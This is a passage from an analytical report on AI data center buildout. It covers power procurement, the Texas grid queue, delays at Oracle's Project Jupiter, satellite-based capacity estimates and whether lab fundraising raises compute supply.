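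| On-site generation | Yes, with equipment, fuel and permits in place | Deposits, often 10% to 15%, and any loss on reselling the equipment |

The Texas charge comes from a rule that state regulators proposed in March 2026. Pablo Vegas, who runs the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, outlined it to state senators in *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). The developer of a one-gigawatt site would have to put up $50 million, and could get 20% of it back by withdrawing early but nothing after signing the final agreement. The $50 million is less than 0.2% of the roughly $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a site costs, so even a signed agreement doesn't prove that anyone will build. But a speculator with an option on land would struggle to raise $50 million.

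Leaving a utility service agreement can cost much more. AEP Ohio's rules, which took effect in July 2025, require new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

### How a raise reaches a power plant

A cloud company or developer that borrows against a lab's contract can use some of the money for deposits to a utility or an equipment maker. Labs seldom sign power purchase agreements themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need, bring new generation online and use less power at peak times, IBTimes UK reports. But Anthropic rents nearly all the computing capacity it uses, and it was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers.

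Hyperscalers sign the largest PPAs, and they don't rely on AI labs' fundraising to pay for them. Amazon agreed in June 2025 to buy 1.92 gigawatts from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. In January 2026 Meta announced nuclear deals for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, partly for its Prometheus campus in Ohio. Susquehanna and the plants supplying part of Meta's total were already running, so for the next few years these contracts mostly change who buys existing power.

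The on-site deals are more closely linked to labs. International Business Times Australia's *Bloom Energy Stock Extends Explosive Rally* compares the main orders for Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

| Site | Size | Date | First power | Latest raise before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Up to 2.8 gigawatts, 1.2 of it contracted | Permit application, April 27, 2026 | First half of 2027, on Oracle's schedule | OpenAI's $122 billion, closed March 31, 2026 |
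| Starbase, Texas (SpaceX) | 4.3 gigawatts | Permit application, November 13, 2026 | Not announced | SpaceX's $75 billion, June 2026 |

Oracle turned to fuel cells because its gas turbines couldn't get through the state's permit process in time. Its application came four weeks after OpenAI closed its round, but the round didn't prompt the switch.

SpaceX is a better candidate for a raise that led to a power project, because the company that raised the money also builds the data centers. Elon Musk told investors in October that power, cooling and infrastructure limited the company more than chips did. But five months after the raise, the 4.3 gigawatts were still only proposed in an application. SpaceX hasn't confirmed an order with Bloom, and most such projects in Texas need an air permit before construction can start, according to Reuters' *SpaceX to use Bloom fuel cells for Texas AI data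 center*.

### Paying to avoid the wait

Connecting to the grid now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to the SemiAnalysis analysis *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Companies with money can get around the wait by installing gas turbines or fuel cells, or by buying land from a firm that already has a connection. Meta is paying for the construction and operation of a dedicated power plant under a deal with the utility Entergy. Oracle's deal with the Michigan utility DTE involves batteries to support its load.

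On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but a lab short of compute can afford the difference. A one-gigawatt site's electricity bill is around $600 million a year, and doubling it with on-site generation would add about 7% to the total annual cost in Epoch AI's model. Rent in recent contracts is about $16 million per megawatt a year, or $1.3 billion a month for a gigawatt of computing capacity. If the chips are already in place, one extra month of rent would cover two years of the added electricity cost.

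A data center can also get power sooner by agreeing to use less of it when the grid is short. Texas has written this into its new connection process. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) explains that each site in the study receives two limits, one for power it can always draw and a higher one for its full demand. Suppose a 500-megawatt site gets a firm limit of 200 megawatts. It has three choices:

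- It can stay at 200 megawatts.
- It can draw up to 500 megawatts if it follows ERCOT's instructions at all times, including orders to cut back.
- It can pair the connection with its own generators.

If ERCOT ordered the whole site off for a total of 100 hours a year, the operator would lose 1.1% of its running time. At the same rent, it would lose around $180,000 per megawatt, compared with $16 million for a year spent waiting. The actual number of hours is uncertain because ERCOT doesn't guarantee any power above the firm limit.

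Developers had to choose one of the flexible options by July 10, 2026. Anthropic's November stock offering therefore came too late to fund a new project in this first study. Applications for the next study should open in summer 2027. A lab that wants power sooner could rent a site that already has a place in the first study, but this would not add any power to the grid.

### Turbines and transformers

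Knuhtsen and colleagues report multi-year lead times for gas turbines. Most other critical electrical equipment takes more than a year. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main product lines for the next three to four years. The longest wait is for a bushing, a small part that insulates the voltage switch inside a large transformer. Suppliers quote three to five years for it, and the transformer can't ship without it.

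Buyers now typically reserve on-site power systems with a deposit of 10% to 15%. Bernstein attributes about 6% of a data center's cost to generators and turbines, which is around $2.3 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity at Epoch AI's prices. The deposit would then be $230 million to $340 million per gigawatt. A site that generates all its own power would need a larger deposit, but a lab or developer that recently raised capital could easily pay it.

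As with chips, a deposit mostly changes who gets the next turbine. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that prepayments shut out buyers with less capital, and that manufacturers give any canceled slot to the next customer. New factories take two to three years to open. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Chinese manufacturers can provide extra supply sooner, and American data centers are quietly buying more from them.

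### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Stack Infrastructure is building for Oracle, which will use it to serve OpenAI. The project has $18 billion in bank loans and about $3 billion of equity from Stack's owner, Blue Owl, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays*. It has no permit to run its gas power plant and no pipeline to supply the plant.

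Project Jupiter's developers first proposed two gas plants and applied for a separate permit for each. New Mexico applies much stricter rules to any site that emits 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year. The applications listed emissions of 249.97 and 248.9 tons, according to KANW's *NMED says data center Project Jupiter’s air quality applications ‘incomplete’* (2025). State officials replied that nobody could enforce a limit that close to the threshold, and found that the plants could emit as much as 388 and 521 tons. In March 2026, after roughly 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision and ordered a hearing. On April 27, Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons.

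The fuel cells still need gas, which would come through a pipeline nearly 18 miles long. The pipeline would cost an estimated $60 million, about a third of 1% of the bank loans. Around 16 of those miles cross federal land, where the government sped up its environmental review, according to Construction Owners' *BLM Expedites Green Chile Pipeline Review*. Part of the rest crosses state trust land, and the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March and again in July. In her second letter, she wrote that the pipeline would benefit the project's investors but not the state's land, Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*.

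The pipeline company, Transwestern, had hoped for a fast-track federal certificate. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected in April because New Mexico's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. Transwestern missed a 30-day deadline to resolve the objection, and FERC opened a full review in May.

| Who gave the date | When | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline contract | September 2025 | Gas by August 15, 2026 |
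| Oracle | June 2026 | First delivery to the customer in the first half of 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | First power in 2029, moved from 2027 |
| Transwestern | August 2026 | Gas by February 1, 2027 |
| A person familiar with the deal | September 2026 | A delay of one year |

Oracle gave its date in *From the Q4 earnings call*, and Transwestern's later date appears in The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). SemiAnalysis chose 2029 for Jupiter because of problems at that site, after Transwestern said in sworn filings that no workable alternative route existed. SemiAnalysis has flagged several high-profile delays early, but it doesn't think delays are widespread. It disputes Sightline Climate's estimate, reported in Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026), that 30% to 50% of this year's projects will be late.

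In September Oracle sent Blue Owl a force majeure notice, which a company uses when events beyond its control keep it from meeting a contract. The notice cited possible delays in securing power, which is Oracle's responsibility under the lease. On the day the news broke, Oracle said the project was still on schedule. The notice doesn't prove that the project will be delayed, because it also lets Oracle pay the lower construction-stage rent for longer, and a careful tenant might send one as a precaution. But Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* cites a source who knew the terms of the deal and described a one-year delay. Bloomberg had reported a planned opening in 2028. If the delay is counted from that date, the source's estimate matches SemiAnalysis's.

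Oracle redesigned the power plant in October and promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by about 35%, from 8.8 million tons a year to 5.7 million, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The whole reduction seems to come from running the fuel cells less. Under the new design, the plant would use 1,600 of its 2,462 megawatts, also a 35% cut. At Epoch AI's ratio for hyperscalers, 1,600 megawatts would support about 1.3 gigawatts of computing equipment, about half the campus's advertised 2.5 gigawatts.

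The redesign also delayed the project, whose finished buildings have no power. State attorneys said that changes so late left the application "not ready for primetime", and in early November the state and the developers asked to postpone the December hearing. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the decision will probably fall to the next administration. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause large data center developments on her first day in office.

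Oracle's schedule now looks very hard to meet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, work on the power plant can't go ahead without the air permit, so gas arriving in February wouldn't be enough. KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter gas* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general is also challenging the federal pipeline review because it left out the data center's emissions.

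More money from OpenAI or Oracle would do little to solve these problems. Money paid for the buildings and for a switch from turbines to fuel cells within a few months, but it couldn't secure the route or the permit. At Shackelford, Texas, where Oracle signed a contract a month earlier than in New Mexico, 115 megawatts of power were available by June, more than a month ahead of schedule. Oracle was paying at both sites, so the difference is probably due to local power supply and politics.

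Pipelines take time to build even after they have every federal permit. FERC approved Boardwalk's $1.1 billion line across Mississippi in September 2026, but gas will start flowing in April 2028 at the earliest, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Approves $1.1B Boardwalk Pipe to Flow M-U Gas to Southeast* (2026).

### The Texas queue

In late March 2026, ERCOT was tracking requests from large users for about 410 gigawatts, about 87% of it for data centers. The queue had grown by 178 gigawatts since the end of 2025, according to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). By the end of July it was close to 500 gigawatts, more than five times Texas's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts.

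Most of the 410 gigawatts of demand in the queue will never exist. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of it as phantom demand. Requests cost little to file, and landowners file them to make a site more attractive to buyers. Hyperscalers routinely hold land in several places and build on only some of it, so a single planned data center can appear in the queue more than once. If a company wants one gigawatt and applies at four sites, the queue grows by four gigawatts.

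Phantom requests also slowed real ones. ERCOT used to study each project separately, and a new request could invalidate the studies for every project in the same area that hadn't yet connected. Those projects then needed another study, sometimes more than once. New funding that sent more developers looking for sites could therefore make everyone wait longer. ERCOT had designed the process for 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*.

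Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, made it harder to hold a place in the queue for a grid connection. Applicants have to prove that they control the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and accept rules for cutting their power use in emergencies. In June 2026 regulators added a process called Batch Zero for sites of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, studies all the qualifying projects together and reserves capacity for them, so later requests can't force a restudy.

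Vegas (2026), in a later *ERCOT Update*, gave preliminary results as of July 28:

| Status in Batch Zero | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, with no further reliability study needed | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible for a share of the available capacity | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded for lack of a technical model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

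The filter removed about three-fifths of the gigawatts. The roughly 205 gigawatts left are still more than twice the state's record demand, so many of these projects will presumably shrink or disappear too. SemiAnalysis's stricter count leaves only 99 gigawatts of the April queue.

The new rules didn't clearly reduce the number of requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that speculative filings had started to slow. The queue grew by only 28 gigawatts between late March and mid-June, but then by about 60 gigawatts over the next six weeks or so, when the Batch Zero deadlines fell. Developers may have rushed to join the queue, as they apparently did in the first quarter, although the July data are preliminary. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and threatened to refuse grid access to projects that don't disclose their owners and finances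 (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

Projects with a place in Batch Zero are still waiting for a grid connection. ERCOT expects to tell them in April 2027 how many megawatts they can have in each year from 2028, and to publish the plan for new transmission lines that fall. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) notes that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside the process, which gives well-funded developers another reason to generate their own power. Other developers enter the process with their own generation. The power company NRG has won conditional entry for a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant that would supply a new data center, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026).

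### The federal orders of June 2026

Outside Texas, FERC is pushing other grid operators to write clearer rules. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional operators it regulates to show within 60 days that their current rules are fair to large users or to propose new ones (Husch Blackwell, 2026). FERC wants faster studies, and it also asked who should pay for new lines and whether large users need new types of transmission service, according to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026). The operators also had a month to report how they would secure enough generation, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

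Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders didn't change any operator's rules by themselves. They could shorten the wait for projects that apply in the next few years by speeding up interconnection studies, but any new transmission lines or power plants those projects need would still have to be built. For a lab that raised money in 2026 and wants a new site running in 2027, on-site generation or a site that already has power is still the more realistic choice.

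## What was delivered, and how long it took

The first chips in a large AI data center start working roughly four to sixteen months after construction begins. Reaching a gigawatt takes fifteen months to almost two and a half years. Companies rarely publish an opening date for each building, so most of these times come from satellite images.

### How to date a data center from above

Epoch AI dates three milestones. Construction starts when land clearing or building work becomes visible. First operation is the earliest sign of live power, or of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place. The last milestone is when facility power, including cooling and losses, reaches one gigawatt.

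Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, which leaves time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch waits for better evidence.

To estimate capacity, Epoch AI counts the cooling units outside a building, measures their fans and calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

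where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Air permits provide a check, because they list the backup generators. At Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

About 80% of the estimates of IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site listed at 1,037 megawatts, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450. The method works least well for Amazon, whose standard buildings have no visible cooling fans. Estimates can also be wrong if Epoch AI misidentifies the equipment, as when it applied its cooling tower model to air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

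Company disclosures have mostly supported the capacity estimates. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted enough chillers at Colossus 2 in Memphis to support about 200 megawatts, and SpaceX later disclosed about 210 megawatts for the first cluster there.

Opening dates are harder to estimate, and errors of a month or two seem normal. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings running at Abilene. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which is only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimated opening of the next two to late May. Even that may be early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a press release from the developer, Crusoe, as evidence that they still weren't online in June.

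### Construction started before the large raises

The dates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), *Colossus 2* (2026), *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) and *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026). Lake Mariner is one of the five sites that Fluidstack rents for Anthropic. Capacity means IT power. The raise listed for each site is the nearest one of $10 billion or more by the lab that first used the site.

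| Site | Construction began | First operation | Nearest large raise | Construction came first by | Current capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 2024 | August 2024 (4 months) | xAI, $20 billion, by February 2026 | Nearly two years | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | xAI, $20 billion, by February 2026 | About a year | 1,246 MW |
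| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | OpenAI, $40 billion, March 2025 | 10 months | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | Anthropic, $13 billion, September 2025 | 19 months | 1,037 MW |
| Lake Mariner, New York | June 2025 | May 2026 (12 months) | Anthropic, $13 billion, September 2025 | 3 months | 210 MW |

The current capacity figures include some forecasts. Oracle confirmed 618 megawatts at Abilene in September, and Epoch AI inferred the remaining 206 megawatts from the pace of earlier buildings. At Lake Mariner, there is direct evidence for only 42 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) added the other 168 on October 31, the date Epoch AI had predicted in August for the second building.

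Construction began before the large raise in all five cases, so none of those raises can explain why the work started. Smaller investments came before construction at two sites. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic a few months before clearing the land at New Carlisle, but Amazon owns the chips there and Anthropic only uses them. Anthropic's $3.5 billion round of March 2025 came three months before construction at Lake Mariner. Work at Abilene started even before OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024.

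This pattern is partly due to the choice of sites, because a list of working data centers favors early starts. A site that a lab ordered after a 2026 raise would hardly have had time to open. The six newer Stargate sites are a better place to look for an effect of fundraising. Construction at all of them began between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, after OpenAI's $40 billion round and before its $122 billion round closed. Together they have about 8 gigawatts of planned facility power. None of it was running in April 2026, and Epoch AI didn't expect five of the six sites to be complete until the end of 2028. If the $40 billion sped up these sites, most of the benefit is still to come. Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI is probably a more direct cause, but the raise may have helped OpenAI win it.

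The money raised could also have affected later phases of the older sites. Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings at Abilene in March 2025, the month of OpenAI's round, and ordered 19 more gas turbines that June. At New Carlisle, the outline of a site for 14 more buildings was visible on February 9, 2026, three days before Anthropic announced its $30 billion Series G. Those buildings should open around March 2028.

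### Why some sites opened faster

The fastest sites reused existing buildings or industrial land. SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, converted a former Electrolux building for Colossus 1. According to Cleanview, the site started up four months after the first mobile generators arrived. Colossus 2 also started from an existing building, with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Lake Mariner is on the site of a former coal plant.

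Build times also depend on the start date used. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start at New Carlisle to September 2024, seven months after the first land clearing, which would cut the time to first operation from 16 months to nine. Cleanview counts from when the buildings began to go up at Abilene, also in September 2024, and gets 12 months instead of 16.

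Comparing Abilene with New Carlisle gives a rough test of whether spending more gets a data center built faster. At Abilene, OpenAI's partners built their own gas plant to avoid waiting for the grid. Crusoe's chief executive has said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, about twice the cost of a typical building without chips. Cleanview estimates that Abilene's first two buildings opened in record time, but faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

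New Carlisle, on grid power, reached one gigawatt of facility power in March 2026, 25 months after land clearing. Abilene probably reached it in November, after 29 months. The extra spending may well have sped up the first buildings, but it didn't get OpenAI to a gigawatt sooner than Amazon got Anthropic to one. Two sites are too few to settle the general question, and Abilene might have waited much longer for a full grid connection.

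### The labs' money and their compute

OpenAI's capacity and its fundraising have grown at about the same rate since the end of 2024. The fundraising totals below are cumulative and include money investors had promised but not yet paid. The figures for Anthropic's spending come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) for 2024 and 2025, and from Epoch AI for the other years.

| | OpenAI's capacity at year-end | OpenAI's raises to date | Anthropic's yearly compute spending | Anthropic's raises to date |
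|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | About $13 billion | $0.4 billion | At least $6 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | About $20 billion | $2.5 billion | $9–12 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | About $60 billion | $6.8 billion | About $33 billion |
| Late 2026 | 5–6 GW, forecast | About $182 billion | Nearly $40 billion, at the third-quarter rate | Up to $222 billion |

Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each lab at the end of 2026. OpenAI's spending implies a similar figure. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is about $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year, assuming capacity grew at a constant percentage rate. At that price, the $50 billion it has committed for 2026 would bring it to about 5.7 gigawatts by December. At the $16 billion per gigawatt-year in recent contracts, it would reach 4.8 gigawatts.

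For Anthropic, 5 to 6 gigawatts looks too high. At the same two prices, its third-quarter spending pays for an average of 2.5 to 2.8 gigawatts, which fits much better with Anthropic's own expectation of more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026. OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so its capacity would still have grown to about two and a half times that in a year.

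OpenAI's money and capacity both roughly tripled in 2025 and, if the forecasts are right, will do so again in 2026, but this doesn't show that one produced the other. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and it seems reasonable to assume a similar lag for OpenAI. In that case, in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, it would have booked the capacity that opened at the end of 2025. It would have booked the capacity opening now before its $122 billion round began.

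| Raise | Date | When compute booked at that time would open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $40 billion | March 2025 | March to September 2026 |
| Anthropic, $13 billion | September 2025 | September 2026 to March 2027 |
| Anthropic, $30 billion | February 2026 | February to August 2027 |
| OpenAI, $122 billion | March 2026 | March to September 2027 |
| Anthropic, $65 billion | May 2026 | May to November 2027 |
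| Anthropic, about $81 billion | November 2026 | November 2027 to May 2028 |

These raises total about $351 billion, but only $53 billion came early enough to pay for new capacity by December 2026, given the usual lag between a raise and new capacity. That lag roughly matches the 12 to 16 months it took to open the first buildings at Lake Mariner, Abilene and New Carlisle. A lab can get capacity sooner by taking over chips that are already running, joining a project already under construction or signing before a raise closes.

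### Did the world total grow faster?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but that slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If the largest raises had greatly increased supply, growth should have risen above 2.5 times, but so far it hasn't. This is only weak evidence against an effect on total supply, because most of the money is too recent and a modest effect wouldn't show up in the data. For example, if the raises added 10% to a year's chip sales, growth would be 2.75 times instead of 2.5, and Epoch AI's data can't confirm whether growth has slowed.

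Hyperscaler spending also followed its earlier trend. In February 2026, the month of Anthropic's $30 billion round and the first $110 billion of OpenAI's, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No raise could have changed much within weeks, but the match suggests that cloud companies weren't already spending more in anticipation of the raises.

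Google's TPU is the best candidate for a break in the trend. Broadcom's shipments doubled from about 1 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026 to 2 million in the third. Anthropic is a very large TPU customer, so its money may have contributed. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that all makers together sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. At the usual growth rate, that would reach nearly 8 million by the third quarter of 2026. Even if Anthropic caused Broadcom's whole increase, it would be only about an eighth of the world's sales that quarter. Broadcom must also have ordered much of the manufacturing before Anthropic's 2026 raises.

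The labs' share of the world's chips has changed much more clearly. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined stock grew nearly fivefold, from about 590,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 2.93 million a year later. The world's stock roughly tripled to 20 million. If the two labs' stock had grown only as fast as the world's, they would have had about 1.8 million. The extra 1.15 million equal about 9% of what chip companies sold in 2025. Some of those chips might not have existed without the labs' demand, and the rest would have gone to other buyers.

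### SpaceX rents out Colossus 1

A lab can add compute quickly without new construction by taking over an existing site, as Anthropic did with xAI's Colossus 1. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the whole site, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. It was to have access within the month, and Epoch AI assumes it had started using the site by June 1. xAI gave up an estimated 276,000 H100e in the move, equal to 23% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

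Anthropic paid heavily for the speed. The rent for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 is up to $15 billion a year, more than double what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build and equip.

The deal could still have increased the amount of computing done. If xAI had been leaving some of the chips idle, Anthropic probably made fuller use of them. The rent might also have helped SpaceX expand Colossus 2, which grew from 490 megawatts in April to 946 in June. But the cooling equipment for that expansion was being installed in January, well before the deal.

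By December, Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. The roof of its third building was half finished in mid-June, weeks after Anthropic moved in. SpaceX raised $75 billion that month, more than the $58 billion that Epoch AI estimates all of Colossus 2 will cost. The expansion so far therefore probably did not depend on Anthropic's rent, although the rent may make SpaceX more willing to build the next site.

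### How many projects are late?

Estimates of the share of data centers due in 2026 that will open late range from almost none to half. Latitude Media reports that the research group Sightline Climate counted 140 large projects due that year, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, and expected 30% to 50% to be delayed. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and a quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed a power source. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects were late. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, so most of the delayed projects should still open eventually.

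SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, reached a similar figure. It judged about 40% of US projects due in 2026 to be at risk of delay and expected major sites for Microsoft, OpenAI and others to finish more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. OpenAI and Oracle replied that their sites were on schedule.

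Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dismissed Sightline's figure. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for the sites that hyperscalers build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for leased ones.

| Source | What it counts | What it compares with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Announced projects, worldwide | Announced opening dates | 30–50% late |
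| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | Companies' deadlines | About 40% at risk |
| SemiAnalysis | North American capacity it considers likely | Its own forecast six months earlier | 1% change for hyperscalers' own sites, under 5% for leased ones |

The estimates can all be right because they use different baselines. If developers announce ten projects of equal size for this year and only six open, 40% are late relative to the announcements. A skeptical analyst who expected six to open would have no reason to revise the forecast.

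Many of the announcements deserve that skepticism. Data City was planned as a 5-gigawatt campus with its first 300 megawatts opening in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of construction in satellite images. The developer of Cloudburst, a project in Texas, promised only 50 of its 1,200 megawatts for 2026, but some public trackers counted all 1,200 as due that year. Their estimates of delayed capacity therefore included more than a gigawatt that the developer had never promised for 2026.

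A late project also doesn't remove its whole capacity from the year. If the capacity opening each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay at every site would reduce the amount opening in a given quarter by about 20%. If only 40% of the capacity slips by three months, the reduction is 8%. The SynMax and SemiAnalysis figures are therefore much closer than they appear in the headlines, though longer delays would widen the gap.

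The firms also have commercial interests. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them, and outsiders can't check its model. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts that model with Epoch AI's, whose method is public. SynMax also sells its monitoring, and its *Vulcan Weekly Research* presents the company's drone flights over Abilene as a demonstration for prospective clients.

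A forecast can also be stable without being accurate. In June, SemiAnalysis said it had successfully predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026. The year was only half over, so the forecast could be compared only with CoreWeave's own guidance.

### What had opened by December 2026

Data center openings so far support SemiAnalysis on the total. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle added about 2 gigawatts of IT power during 2026, or roughly 2.8 gigawatts of facility power. That is more than half of the 5 gigawatts that Sightline found under construction, if Sightline counted whole facilities. Three sites probably didn't make up that much of the world's construction, so Sightline's figure looks too low. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts.

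Microsoft's experience also suggests a small loss. It cut its spending forecast by $5 billion, or less than 3%, because of late deliveries.

But the openings also contradict SemiAnalysis's claim that serious projects are staying on schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five of the largest sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. These sites belonged to rich, experienced companies or their partners, and construction was already well advanced.

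| Site | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Apparently not yet, with 636 MW of IT power |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Apparently not yet, with 676 MW of IT power |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

All five data centers have taken longer than Epoch AI predicted less than a year in advance. The three that reached the milestone were two to four months late. Prometheus is at least six months behind, though an error in its estimated size could explain part of that. Epoch AI predicted the size of Colossus 2 more accurately. It expected 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the site now has about 1.48 million.

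Forecasts made in June 2026 were somewhat more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1.1 million H100e by July 1, and it did so two weeks early. New Carlisle took about four months longer than expected to reach 820,000. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was expected to reach 990,000 by mid-November, which would make it the third-largest in the world, but it isn't yet among Epoch AI's top five.

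For its main example, Shackelford in Texas, SynMax compared the construction visible in April with a delivery date in late 2026 for all 1.4 gigawatts, and concluded that at most one building would be ready. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) still showed no computing equipment running in July, and Epoch AI expects the full campus at the end of 2028. But the developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building for late 2026, and only as a finished shell for the tenant to equip. Oracle could therefore truthfully say that the first building was on time, even though SynMax was right about the campus as a whole.

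The first building at Milam, the other Texas site that SynMax flagged, was due by October, according to filings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* shows the building's frame and roof still under construction and no capacity running, but this appears to be based on a March image, so it doesn't show whether the building was finished on time.

Smaller developers have missed their targets by more. DataOne promised Nebius 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running by that date. Core Scientific told investors it would deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, some of it at Denton, Texas. Satellite images from late October showed several buildings at Denton without chillers. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity there more than tripled between the end of December and late February, so most of the missing equipment arrived early in 2026.

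Lack of money doesn't appear to be a main cause of these delays. In New Jersey, suppliers delivered equipment late and the electrical and cooling work took longer than planned. Core Scientific cited permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. Construction executives in Texas reported a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. A developer with more cash can offer higher wages, but if it hires electricians away from another data center, that site falls behind instead.

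## Which early indicators can be trusted

Satellite images of a finished data center show new capacity only a few months before it opens. Funding rounds, contracts and equipment orders come much earlier, but many never lead to a building, or lead to one that a developer was going to build anyway.

### What makes an indicator good

A useful early indicator has five qualities:

1. It comes early enough for someone to act on it.
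2. Faking it or backing out costs real money.
3. It counts each gigawatt once.
4. Its publisher seldom revises it.
5. It has predicted delivered capacity before.

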